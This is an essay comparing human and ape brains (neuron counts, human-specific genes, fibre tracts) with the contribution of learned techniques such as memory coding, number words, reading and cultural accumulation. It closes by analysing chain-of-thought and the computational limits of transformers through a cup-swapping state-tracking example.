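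*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. It also cites a study that digitally stretched a chimpanzee brain to match a human one and found that the prefrontal and outer temporal areas had to stretch more than others. But in a 2016 study directed by Herculano-Houzel, Gabi and colleagues found that the prefrontal region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, and that its volume is as expected for a primate with that many neurons.

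Researchers draw the border of the prefrontal cortex in different places, and a region's share of the cortical surface can differ from its share of the neurons, which may explain part of this conflict. The 8% figure counts against the idea that evolution added neurons disproportionately to the prefrontal cortex. But even if the proportion stayed the same, humans have well over twice as many prefrontal neurons as chimpanzees, with about 1.3 billion (8% of 16 billion) compared with about half a billion (8% of 6 to 7 billion).

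Connections between brain areas are a better place to look for a change in design. The best-known example is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that joins areas of the frontal and temporal lobes used in language. Brain imaging indicates that it reaches further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees. Some of this difference could result from people's lifelong use of language, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it.

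Brain size also affects wiring, so not every difference in wiring is a new design. According to Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, the number of cortical neurons that send fibres over long distances grows more slowly than the total number of cortical neurons, roughly as *N*^0.84. With 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, a person would have only about 2.2 times as many long-range ones. A larger primate brain therefore has somewhat more local wiring even if nothing else about it changes. This trend does not explain why a particular bundle of fibres would reach a different place. The arcuate fasciculus is probably the clearest inherited difference that does not show up in neuron counts. However, it is evidence of better equipment for language in particular, so its contribution to generality depends on how much of generality comes through language.

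### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which divide in the fetal brain. If a progenitor makes more progenitors before it starts making neurons, the cortex ends up with more neurons. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* explains that basal progenitors, which sit away from the brain's inner surface, are the main source of cortical neurons. In mice, about 90% of basal progenitors belong to a type that divides little, while in primates half are basal radial glia, which can divide many times.

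People have a gene called ARHGAP11B that affects these cells and that no other living species has. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* dates it to about five million years ago, when part of an older gene was duplicated. A later mutation gave its protein a new ending. Researchers have tested it in several ways:

- **In mice,** adding the gene to the embryonic brain increased the number of basal progenitors.
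- **In ferrets,** whose brains are folded like ours, Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found many more basal radial glia. The ferrets also went on producing neurons for longer and ended up with more of them in the upper layers of the cortex.
- **In chimpanzee organoids,** which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, the gene doubled the number of basal progenitors. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* also reports the reverse experiment. Blocking the protein in human organoids lowered the number of basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level.

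The organoid results are the most convincing because they suggest both that the gene is enough to raise chimpanzee progenitor numbers and that human tissue needs it to maintain its own. But they measure progenitors in a dish, so any effect on the size of the adult cortex is an inference, and any effect on general intelligence is an even more tentative one.

NOTCH2NL is a family of genes that arose from partial copies of an older gene, NOTCH2. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* describes the first experiments. One team added NOTCH2NLA to embryonic mouse brains and found more dividing basal progenitors. Another team added NOTCH2NLB and found no effect on basal progenitors, but more cells near the inner surface remained progenitors. In human progenitors grown from stem cells, extra NOTCH2NLB made each starting cell produce more descendants, including more neurons.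 *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that removing NOTCH2NL made progenitors turn into neurons early, so fewer neurons formed overall. The same review links deletions of these genes in people to unusually small heads and duplications to unusually large ones. The link is suggestive, but the deleted or duplicated DNA also contains other genes.

Both cases are inherited and specific to humans, so both are brainware in the sense used here. But they mostly produce more cells of kinds that other primates already have. The extra upper-layer neurons in ferrets are a partial exception, since neurons in those layers form many of the connections between cortical areas. Even there, the gene changed the proportions of an existing cortex and did not create a new part.

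### What a count of genetic differences can show

Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at a little over 1% of the letters that can be lined up, or tens of millions of letters. Most of these differences probably have no noticeable effect. The list is much shorter if researchers look only for new genes that are active in the developing cortex. *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes* found 15 human-specific genes that are especially active in the progenitor cells of the fetal cortex.

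Neither number measures how much the design changed. According to *The Gliocentric Brain*, ARHGAP11B gained its effect on basal progenitors from the replacement of a single C by a G, a change it calls "tiny on a genomic scale". Similarly, one edited character in a program can make it repeat a step 60 times instead of 6, or replace addition with multiplication. Both count as one edit, although the first makes the program do more of the same and the second makes it do something else.

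Counting can also miss what a gene does. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) notes that several other primates have sequences resembling NOTCH2NL, but that the protein seems to appear only in the developing human brain. A count of sequences would therefore understate how unusual humans are. Genes also act in combination, so one with a large effect in a human brain might do little in a brain without the genes it acts with.

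Comparisons of genomes are more useful for finding candidate genetic changes and estimating when they appeared. They also give some reason to doubt that evolution built an elaborate new brain module from nothing in a few million years, because that would probably have taken many coordinated changes. A small change to how the whole cortex learns is much less doubtful on these grounds.

### Two ways to read the evidence

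Jacob Cannell argues in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* that the brain is a general learning system with very little built-in knowledge. He says such a system has three parts: a starting bias towards some models of the world, a measure of what counts as good, and a learning algorithm. Evolution supplies these, along with a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and experience supplies the rest. This is nearly the opposite of Tooby and Cosmides's view.

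Cannell's argument rests partly on how little information a genome can hold. A genome could specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but not in one with billions. For a large brain, it has to describe whole modules, each built by repeating a simple pattern. Cannell puts the human primary visual cortex at about 200 million neurons, but he sees no reason to think it takes more genetic information than any other module. On this view, evolution can enlarge a module with almost no new design, which fits well with what ARHGAP11B does.

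His best-known evidence is a 2000 experiment in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That part developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. Some blind people have also learned to find their way by listening to the echoes of clicks, and process the echoes largely in cortex that would otherwise serve vision.

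These results make it hard to believe that evolution wires each area in detail for its job. They show less about human generality, because learning to handle a new kind of signal falls far short of learning algebra. And if ferrets have the same kind of learning system, that system isn't what makes people different. Cannell answers that a small universal learner is as general as a large one in theory, but that in practice a difference in quantity can become one in quality. He may be right, but his answer attributes the difference almost entirely to size, and he doesn't show that size is enough. He also acknowledges that the same areas appear in the same places in every brain, which seems to favour evolved modules.

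A little evidence suggests that the number of neurons matters more than their layout. The bird equivalent of the cortex has no layers or columns. In *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave 83 people anonymized descriptions of how two parrots and two monkeys behave in the wild. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw each have a little over 3 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about half as many. Overall, people judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent, mostly because those animals used tools, and rated neither birds nor primates higher as a group. A survey about four animals can't establish much, but if intelligence depended mainly on a layered cortex, the monkeys should have been rated higher than the parrots.

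The other reading is that a few inherited changes were decisive. In the conversations of September 2021, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the view of Yudkowsky and Soares roughly as follows: chimpanzees lack the kind of general thinking that changes the world, and the step from none of it to the human level came between chimpanzees and humans. This summary doesn't specify what the step consisted of. The connections that serve language are one candidate. Other candidates would not be visible in the brain's anatomy. In the same conversations, as recorded by Shulman and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman listed some inherited traits that may affect people's abilities without changing brain size, such as curiosity, how people divide their attention between abstractions and their immediate surroundings, and the motivation to follow a chain of thought.

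Shulman cited figures suggesting that traits other than brain size matter. Among people, brain volume correlates with measures of cognitive ability at about 0.3 to 0.4, and one study found a genetic correlation of 0.24, so most of the inherited variation in ability must come from something other than size. But he pointed out that much of this variation may come from slightly harmful mutations, which would explain little about what originally set people apart from chimpanzees.

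The two readings imply different results for an experiment that nobody could or should carry out. Suppose a chimpanzee grew a brain of 86 billion neurons according to the ordinary primate rule, had a human-length childhood and grew up among people. If Cannell is right, it should learn most of what a person can, but if a few decisive changes were needed, it would still be unable to hold a conversation, despite being remarkably clever for a chimpanzee. Chimpanzee organoids with ARHGAP11B are the closest anyone has come to this experiment, but tissue in a dish doesn't show the behavior needed to decide between the two readings.

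### Why elephants and orcas went another way

Elephants are a problem for the view that brain size or total neuron count determines intelligence, but not for the view that the number of cortical neurons does. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, possibly because of specialised senses and movements; Shulman suggested control of the trunk. *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* gives the elephant's cortex only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human figure.

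This still doesn't explain why no elephant or whale lineage evolved a cortex like ours. Shulman's first suggestion was that extra intelligence would have helped them less. He noted that IQ predicts success at complex jobs such as medicine much better than at simple manual ones, with correlations of perhaps 0.6 and 0.2. He guessed that the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05 for an animal that has no hands or spends its days grazing. The benefit of being smarter would then be four to ten times smaller than for people.

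As Shulman recognised, a brain of a given size uses a smaller share of a bigger animal's energy. Elephants weigh about 40 times as much as people, and orcas 60 times or more. An animal's energy use rises with roughly the three-quarters power of its mass, so elephants and orcas should use about 16 and 22 times as much energy as we do. If these numbers are right, the brain's share of energy use falls by more than its benefit does, and elephants and orcas should have evolved more intelligence than us. The correlations for animals are guesses, so this hardly refutes the explanation from low returns, but low returns alone don't seem to explain why they didn't.

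Shulman's point about neuron density helps explain how two lineages could have the same general kind of learning system, while only one could add many neurons to it without needing a huge brain. Primates and birds pack many more neurons into each gram of brain than most other animals do, which Shulman called a "hardware" rather than a "software" innovation. If our brains scaled as rodent brains do, one with our number of neurons would weigh 35 kg, about four times as much as the heaviest known whale brain. Signals also take longer to cross large, sparse brains. Shulman said he still didn't find these explanations fully satisfying without more detailed data on how brains had changed, which seems fair.

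Other apes also had hands and the primate packing of neurons, but perhaps not enough food to support a larger brain. In her chapter in *In the Light of Evolution*, Herculano-Houzel estimates that a billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day in any species. Modern humans have roughly 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, so they would need about 360 more kilocalories a day, and apes already spend much of their time eating. She supports the proposal that cooking made the larger brain possible by providing more energy from the same food in less time. If that is right, a learned technique helped fuel the new brainware, which makes it harder to treat learned techniques and brainware as rival explanations.

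### How far "no new brainware" holds

The answer depends on how closely one compares brains. People have almost no brain parts that other primates lack. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*, a 2026 review, notes that primates even share almost all their brain structures and cell types with mice. If a new structure means a new organ, human generality very probably did not need one.

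The claim that human generality arose without new brainware is false if brainware includes the amount of neural equipment, as it does here, because people inherit about ten billion more cortical neurons than chimpanzees do. It is also false for genes and fibre bundles, where humans have new features, although the best-understood genes mainly enlarge the cortex. Nobody knows whether there was a change in the learning algorithm, the rules that determine how experience changes connections and what is worth attending to. Such a change would not show up in neuron counts, and it might have needed very few mutations.

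This is not enough to support the add-on claim, which also requires techniques to have produced most of human generality. Human ancestors could have gained most of their generality from extra neurons, without a new organ or much help from technique. Adult chimpanzees and people differ in what they have learned as well as in what they inherited, so comparing their brains can't show how much each contributed. A better test is to compare people who have much the same inherited brains but have learned different techniques.

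## What do learned techniques add to a human brain?

The simplest comparison follows one person before and after learning a technique, because the inherited brain stays the same. In the late 1970s, William Chase and Anders Ericsson, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, did this with an undergraduate whose memory and intelligence were average for a college student. Their papers call him SF, but Ericsson later gave his name, Steve Faloon, in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*.

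### One student's memory for digits

A person's digit span is the longest list of random digits they can repeat in order after hearing it once. Most people manage about seven, and psychologists had long taken this as a basic limit on short-term memory, which holds things in mind for a few seconds. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) describe reading digits to SF at one per second. They made the next list one digit longer if he repeated the digits correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. For four days he mostly repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. He reached eight or nine and told the researchers he could go no further, but on the fifth day his span jumped past ten.

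SF was a very good long-distance runner, and he had started turning groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Some groups can't be times, so he also used ages and dates. He remembered 896 as a very old man, aged 89.6, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. This coding turned three or four arbitrary digits into one meaningful item, which SF could store in long-term memory alongside what he already knew about running.

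He also had to remember the order of the groups. Another student in the experiments coded digits as dates and times of day, but tried to hold all her groups in short-term memory. She got stuck at about 18 digits, or four groups. SF decided before each list how he would divide it up, and assigned each group a place in the plan. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, explain that he later collected the groups into larger groups, and then collected those into larger ones still. If each level holds about four items, *n* levels have room for

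*4ⁿ*

digits, which is 16 for two levels, 64 for three and 256 for four. This simplified arithmetic leaves out how long it takes to store each group, but it shows why adding a level helped so much.

SF's span was 38 digits after about six months. A year later it was 70, as Chase and Ericsson (1979) told a conference. It peaked at 82 after about two years and more than 250 hours of practice.

The researchers checked that the technique was responsible for SF's digit span. Before he had invented codes for ages and years, they gave him lists that he could not turn into running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When every group could be read as a plausible running time, his span rose by more than 25%. In another test, he recited the alphabet as fast as he could for 20 seconds before recalling the digits. He forgot only the last group, so the rest of the list must already have been in long-term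 memory.

But after hundreds of hours of practice with digits, his span for random consonants was still about seven. Even with digits, he almost always used groups of three or four, and he never combined more than three or four of these into a larger group. Chase and Ericsson concluded that his short-term memory had the same capacity as before, and that he had learned a way around the limit.

The researchers taught the technique to a second runner, who reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, though his consonant span did not improve either. He was a good choice because the codes depend on knowing a lot about running. Three months into the experiment, SF could sort running times into 210 categories. Someone who had never followed the sport would have needed different codes.

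Grouping can be applied more widely than SF applied it. Stage performers memorise words, names and numbers with the method of loci, imagining each item at a familiar place. SF could probably have built a code for consonants too, but he would have had to start almost from the beginning. Expert memory is often narrow in this way. A chess master can reproduce a position of up to 32 pieces after seeing it for five seconds, while a novice remembers three or four pieces. When the pieces are placed at random, the master does about as badly as the novice.

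### Number words

The Pirahã are a hunter-gatherer people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language seems to have no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) tested this by adding spools of thread one at a time and asking Pirahã speakers how many there were. Everyone called a single spool *hói*. But when the researchers started with ten spools and took them away, some speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so the word probably means something like "few".

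Before this naming test, fourteen adults had tried to match quantities. A researcher set out some spools, and the participant had to put out the same number of balloons. The results depended on whether the participant had to remember the amount:

- **Spools in a line, in full view:** 54 of 56 attempts were correct.
- **Spools in a line, then hidden behind a folder:** 24 of 56 were correct.
- **Spools dropped one by one into a cup:** 12 of 36 were correct.

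The errors grew with the number of spools, as they do when people estimate. For the hidden line, the typical spread was about 15% of the quantity, or one and a half balloons for ten spools.

The Pirahã speakers evidently understood that with one balloon too many, the quantities no longer matched, although they have no word for "one". They lacked a way to remember an exact amount once the objects were out of sight. An earlier study by the psychologist Peter Gordon had found errors even with the objects in full view, which suggested that people without number words might not have the idea of an exact quantity. Frank and colleagues suspect that those errors occurred because the batteries Gordon used had rolled about on an uneven surface.

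Pirahã adults differ from most experimental participants in many ways besides vocabulary, so the matching results alone don't prove that number words make the difference. Science News' *Numbers beyond words* reported wide disagreement about what the results show. The best supporting evidence comes from English speakers. *Language as a Cognitive Technology* (Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson, 2008) found that Americans performed much like the Pirahã when they were prevented from counting. *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* (Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues) likewise found that people lose track of exact quantities while doing another verbal task. These participants had known how to count since childhood, but still had to estimate when they couldn't use the technique.

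### Reading

Reading is a more demanding technique, and its effects show up in brain scans. For *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned at school as children. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons.

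A small area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to strings of letters in people who read better. Differences in reading skill accounted for about 46% of the variation in this response. Writing is too recent for a dedicated reading area to have evolved, and this area also responds to faces and tools. Learning to read apparently repurposes part of the brain that people already use to recognise shapes.

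Reading also affected the response to speech. A region just behind the primary hearing area responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences in readers as in people who could not read. Dehaene and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that learning to read makes people better at handling the separate sounds in words, a skill needed to work out what is left of "stop" without the "s". Practice with written words therefore improves a skill with spoken ones, a kind of transfer that SF never showed.

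The area that had come to specialise in letters responded slightly less to faces, mainly in people who had learned to read as children. Nobody knows whether this makes readers any worse at recognising faces.

Nearly all the other changes also appeared in people who had learned to read as adults, so the brain does not have to acquire this technique while it is still growing. However, the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned. Some differences in the brain's response to faces and houses were associated with living in a city, whether or not someone could read. A stronger response also does not necessarily mean a better ability. Still, it is hard to think of an explanation other than learning to read for why the letter area responded so strongly in people who had learned without going to school.

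### Narrow and widely useful techniques

SF's technique raised his score about elevenfold on a test that some psychologists had treated as a basic measure of intelligence, but his score with consonants did not change. The consonant score is a better guide to what had happened than the first test, by which he would have counted as a genius.

Number words may give a smaller improvement on any one task, but far more tasks need them. Someone who can remember exact quantities can keep accounts, follow a recipe for forty people and learn arithmetic. A technique can be widely useful because many tasks need it directly, or because it makes other techniques easier to learn. Few tasks needed SF's running times, and they did not make other techniques easier to learn. Reading is useful in both ways, and more broadly than number words, because it gives a person access to whatever others have written down,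 including instructions for other techniques.

But neither reading nor number words can explain why people are more general than chimpanzees. Pirahã speakers have no number words, and the ten adults in the Brazilian group could not read. All of them still learned a language and the many practical skills of their communities, which no chimpanzee has done. Our species also had no writing for nearly all of its history. If techniques did produce human generality, they must be much older and more universal than reading and number words. The best candidates are language, learning from other people, and reasoning about what other people think.

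### What toddlers can do and apes cannot

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the same physical and social tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

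| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Scores for different kinds of task aren't directly comparable because participants could get most of the physical tasks right by guessing but only about a third of the social ones. Comparing species on the same tasks is safer. The chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks overall and were much better with the stick. The children were more than eight times as likely to solve a problem after watching someone else do it.

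Herrmann and colleagues argue that people evolved special social abilities that let children learn what their culture has already worked out. They expect a child who grew up outside any culture to develop few of the thinking skills that set people apart. On this account, a toddler is not much better than a chimpanzee at solving physical problems alone, but is far better equipped to learn other people's solutions.

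The researchers also mention that the human advantage may instead be a general ability to reason about things nobody can see, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes at some physical tasks that required inferring a hidden cause, such as working out which cup held a reward from the noise it made when shaken.

Age also complicates the comparison. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and many were close to adulthood, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A larger brain could give a general advantage that only becomes obvious later. The children had also spent two and a half years among people who talked to them, pointed at things and showed them how things worked. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, but they had not been raised as human children are. The experiment therefore can't separate social abilities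 that children inherit from ones they had already learned.

### Are imitation, mindreading and language learned?

In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture supplies some of the mental machinery people use to learn from others, as well as the material they learn. Many researchers assume that people inherit this machinery. Heyes uses reading as her model. Nobody inherits the ability to read, but in an experienced reader it is fast, automatic and tied to a particular part of the brain, much as an inherited ability might be. She argues that imitation and mindreading (working out what other people believe or want) develop in a similar way, and more tentatively makes the same case for language.

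Heyes's account of imitation is the most detailed. To copy a smile, a baby has to match a face it can see with movements it can only feel. She argues that babies learn these matches through ordinary association. Parents constantly copy their babies' expressions, and each time they do, the baby sees an expression while making it. Babies can also learn from mirrors and from doing things at the same time as other people. If she is right, babies need no inherited mechanism for this matching.

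Heyes accepts that people inherit a friendlier temperament than chimpanzees, a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices, and stronger general abilities to learn, remember and control themselves. These inherited traits are brainware, so even her theory does not imply that a chimpanzee could acquire the gadgets.

Critics have often cited abilities that seem to appear too early for babies to have learned them. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies only two or three weeks old copied gestures such as sticking out the tongue. In a much more thorough test in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no good evidence that they imitated anything, though Meltzoff and others have criticised the study's methods. Early mindreading is also disputed. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found that 15-month-olds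 looked longer when a person acted against her own false belief, as though this surprised them, but several later attempts to reproduce such results failed. The evidence from early development is therefore weaker than it once seemed, although it hasn't been refuted.

Some of the best evidence on both sides comes from Nicaragua. From the late 1970s, new schools there brought together deaf children who had never had a shared language, and the children created one. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas later tested whether signers could predict what someone with a false belief would do. Adults from the first group of pupils, who had few signs for thinking and believing, did worse than younger signers, who had more. About two years later, the adults had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. This fits Heyes's view that people learn mindreading partly from how others talk about minds.

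The same language is a problem for a purely cultural account of language. No adult taught it to the children, and later pupils made its grammar more systematic than what they had learned from older pupils. This suggests that children inherit a strong readiness for language, even if they needed a community and several years to develop a full one. On balance, Heyes has a good case that imitation is culturally learned and a reasonable one that mindreading is, but language probably depends much more on what children inherit.

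### How techniques accumulate

Whether people inherit or learn the ability to copy one another, copying lets them build on techniques they could not have invented alone. Michael Tomasello, one of the researchers who compared toddlers with apes, calls this the ratchet effect. If children copy a technique accurately, their generation keeps it and can add to it. Chimpanzees also have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these show little sign of becoming more elaborate over time.

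In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates how much people depend on learned techniques with the story of Robert Burke and William Wills, explorers who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local Yandruwandha people gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then made their own, but skipped traditional preparation steps that probably removed a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They grew weaker while eating plenty of nardoo, and both died. Their brains were as capable as anyone's, but they could not reinvent in a few weeks what others had worked out over many generations.

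Henrich also published a mathematical model of the process in 2004. Suppose *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, because the skill is hard to learn. Copies also vary, with a spread of *β*, so once in a while a learner does better than the teacher. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

*Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)*

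where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. The first term is what the group loses through poor copying, and the second is what it gains from lucky improvements, which are more common when more people try. Skill grows only if the second term is larger. If the typical loss is six times the spread, a group needs about 230 learners to improve at all. If the loss is eight times the spread, it needs nearly 1,700.

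In this model, a group can lose techniques without any change in its members' brains. Henrich applied it to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The island had a few thousand inhabitants, and the archaeological record suggests that they stopped making bone tools and some other complex equipment. Critics dispute both this reading of the record and the general link between population size and complex tools, so the Tasmanian case is far from settled. The model's claim that accurate copying matters is more secure. Writing and better teaching both reduce *α*. People who can read can return to an exact description when they forget a step, which is another way reading helps them acquire other techniques.

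### What a brain needs before it can learn them

A technique is only useful to a brain that can learn it. Frank and colleagues note that human adults routinely handle exact numbers in ways that other animals cannot, even after extensive training. Language is harder to learn, and the bonobo Kanzi is among the apes who have come closest. He grew up around researchers who communicated with keyboards of symbols, and learned his first symbols by watching them try to teach his adoptive mother. In a 1993 study by Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues, he responded correctly to 72% of 660 unfamiliar spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. But two-year-olds soon start telling stories and asking why things happen, and Kanzi never did anything comparable.

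Giving an ape a human upbringing produces some real gains, but nothing close to human generality. Nobody could ethically test the opposite case by raising a human with no culture at all, but if Herrmann and colleagues are right, that human brain would not show much of human generality either. The large difference appears only when the brain and the accumulated techniques are both present, and then there is no straightforward way to say how much each contributes.

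Henrich thinks techniques and brains also shaped each other over evolutionary time. Once a group had useful techniques, people who were better at learning them had more surviving children. Their descendants could learn more, so more techniques built up, which gave good learners a further advantage. This would help to explain why human brains grew so large even though toddlers are no better than chimpanzees at many physical problems. It also weakens the fourth premise of the add-on argument, that most of the gain in generality came from techniques and little from brain structures. Techniques may have supplied most of what people now know how to do, but they could build up only because evolution was also making brains better at learning them.

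## What would a cognitive technique be in a machine-learning system?

Practising a technique changes a person's brain, but a finished language model's weights stay the same while it runs, so a technique can only change the text the model reads, the number of times it runs and the programs connected to it. Developers mainly use five such techniques: writing out intermediate steps, checking and backtracking, trying many solutions and selecting one, keeping notes, and calling tools. Written steps have by far the most developed theory, and the other techniques mostly build on them.

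### Writing out intermediate steps

A layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have computed, at the same position in the text or an earlier one. The bottom layer therefore can't use a result from the top layer unless the model writes it down as a token. That token enters at the bottom on the next pass, and every layer can work on the result again. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A model with 80 layers can do 80 layers of work in sequence if it answers at once, but about 80,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens first, using the same layers and weights.

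The obvious human counterpart is working on paper or talking a problem through to oneself. Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, explores the idea that language models could do for a larger system some of what inner speech does for people. But a person can keep thinking without writing, whereas a transformer has to produce another token to continue. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Looped networks avoid this limit by running the same layers repeatedly without producing a token each time. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that they can match written steps, but they are a different design.

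### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five identical cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 2. Someone swaps the cups in two positions, then in another two, and so on. A model receives the list of swaps as text and must output the ball's final position.

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions exchanged | 1 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 3 and 5 | 2 and 4 |
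| Ball afterwards | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The first case is a single pass, in which the model has to answer as soon as it has read the list. If each layer followed the ball through one swap, a thousand swaps would need a thousand layers. Combining neighbouring swaps takes fewer layers, but the layer that combines swaps 5 and 6 doesn't yet have the ball's position, so it has to compute what those swaps do to all five cups. The result can be written as five digits, which give the new positions of the cups that began in positions 1 to 5. Swaps 1 and 2 together give 21543, because they exchange the cups in positions 1 and 2 and the cups in positions 3 and 5, and leave the cup in position 4 where it is.

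| Round | Combined moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: 21543. Swaps 3–4: 43215. Swaps 5–6: 21354. Swaps 7–8: 14523 |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: 34512. Swaps 5–8: 41532 |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: 53241 |

The second digit of 53241 is 3, so a ball that starts in position 2 ends in position 3. The combinations within a round can all happen at once. Eight swaps take three rounds and 1,024 take ten, because each doubling of the list adds one round.

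Trained models seem to do something very like this. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of rearrangements, then examined what each layer had computed and replaced parts of the computation with parts from other inputs. They found that deeper layers combined longer stretches of the sequence. Some models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible arrangements of five items, and then chose among the remaining arrangements less reliably. They found no sign that any model followed the items one move at a time.

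A model with a fixed number of layers will run out of rounds if the sequence is long enough, but that length may be large. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated how long a sequence a transformer can handle on problems of this type, where the number of possible states is fixed. A 32-layer model can handle 107 symbols and an 80-layer model about 440,000, so each doubling of the length requires about four more layers.

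If the model writes the ball's position after each swap, as in the bottom row of the first table, it needs only the last number it wrote and the next swap to work out the next number. For example, if the ball is in position 4 and the next swap exchanges positions 4 and 5, the model writes 5. Each step is equally easy, so a thousand swaps require a thousand written numbers but no extra layers.

Li and colleagues (2024) tested transformers on rearranging five items. Without written steps, the models mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing among five positions. With written steps, even models with few layers could learn the task. The researchers also trained some models to output the partial results while reading the sequence, without letting them use those results as input. These models had the same extra information during training but did much worse, so most of the benefit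 must have come from reading the steps back. Li and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that writing a row of dots before the answer doesn't help, since the dots take up as many tokens as real working but don't hold any results.

### What a transformer can compute

Computer scientists describe these limits using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them as the input gets longer. Five are relevant here:

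- **AC⁰** contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve using AND, OR and NOT gates. Such a circuit can't tell whether most of its inputs are 1.
- **TC⁰** adds gates that can tell this, so its circuits can count. The number of layers is still fixed, however long the input.
- **NC¹** allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the method of combining swaps, but each gate has at most two inputs.
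- **L** contains the problems that a program can solve with a tiny working memory, enough for a few counters.
- **P** contains the problems that a program can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² for an input of *n* symbols.

Each class contains the ones before it. AC⁰ has been proved smaller than TC⁰, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most researchers expect TC⁰ to be smaller than both NC¹ and P.

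The cup game matters because rearranging five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) treats it as the standard example of state tracking, the task of finding the result of a series of changes described in a text. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), ordinary phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" have a similar structure, because each relation moves the reader from one person to another.

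Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that following identical objects in a video is equally hard for any number of objects from five up. With fewer there may be shortcuts. With two cups, for example, you only need to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. Their proof concerns whether every cup has returned to its starting place, but following one ball is no easier in general. If a circuit could follow a ball from any starting cup, five copies run side by side could recover the whole arrangement with hardly any extra layers.

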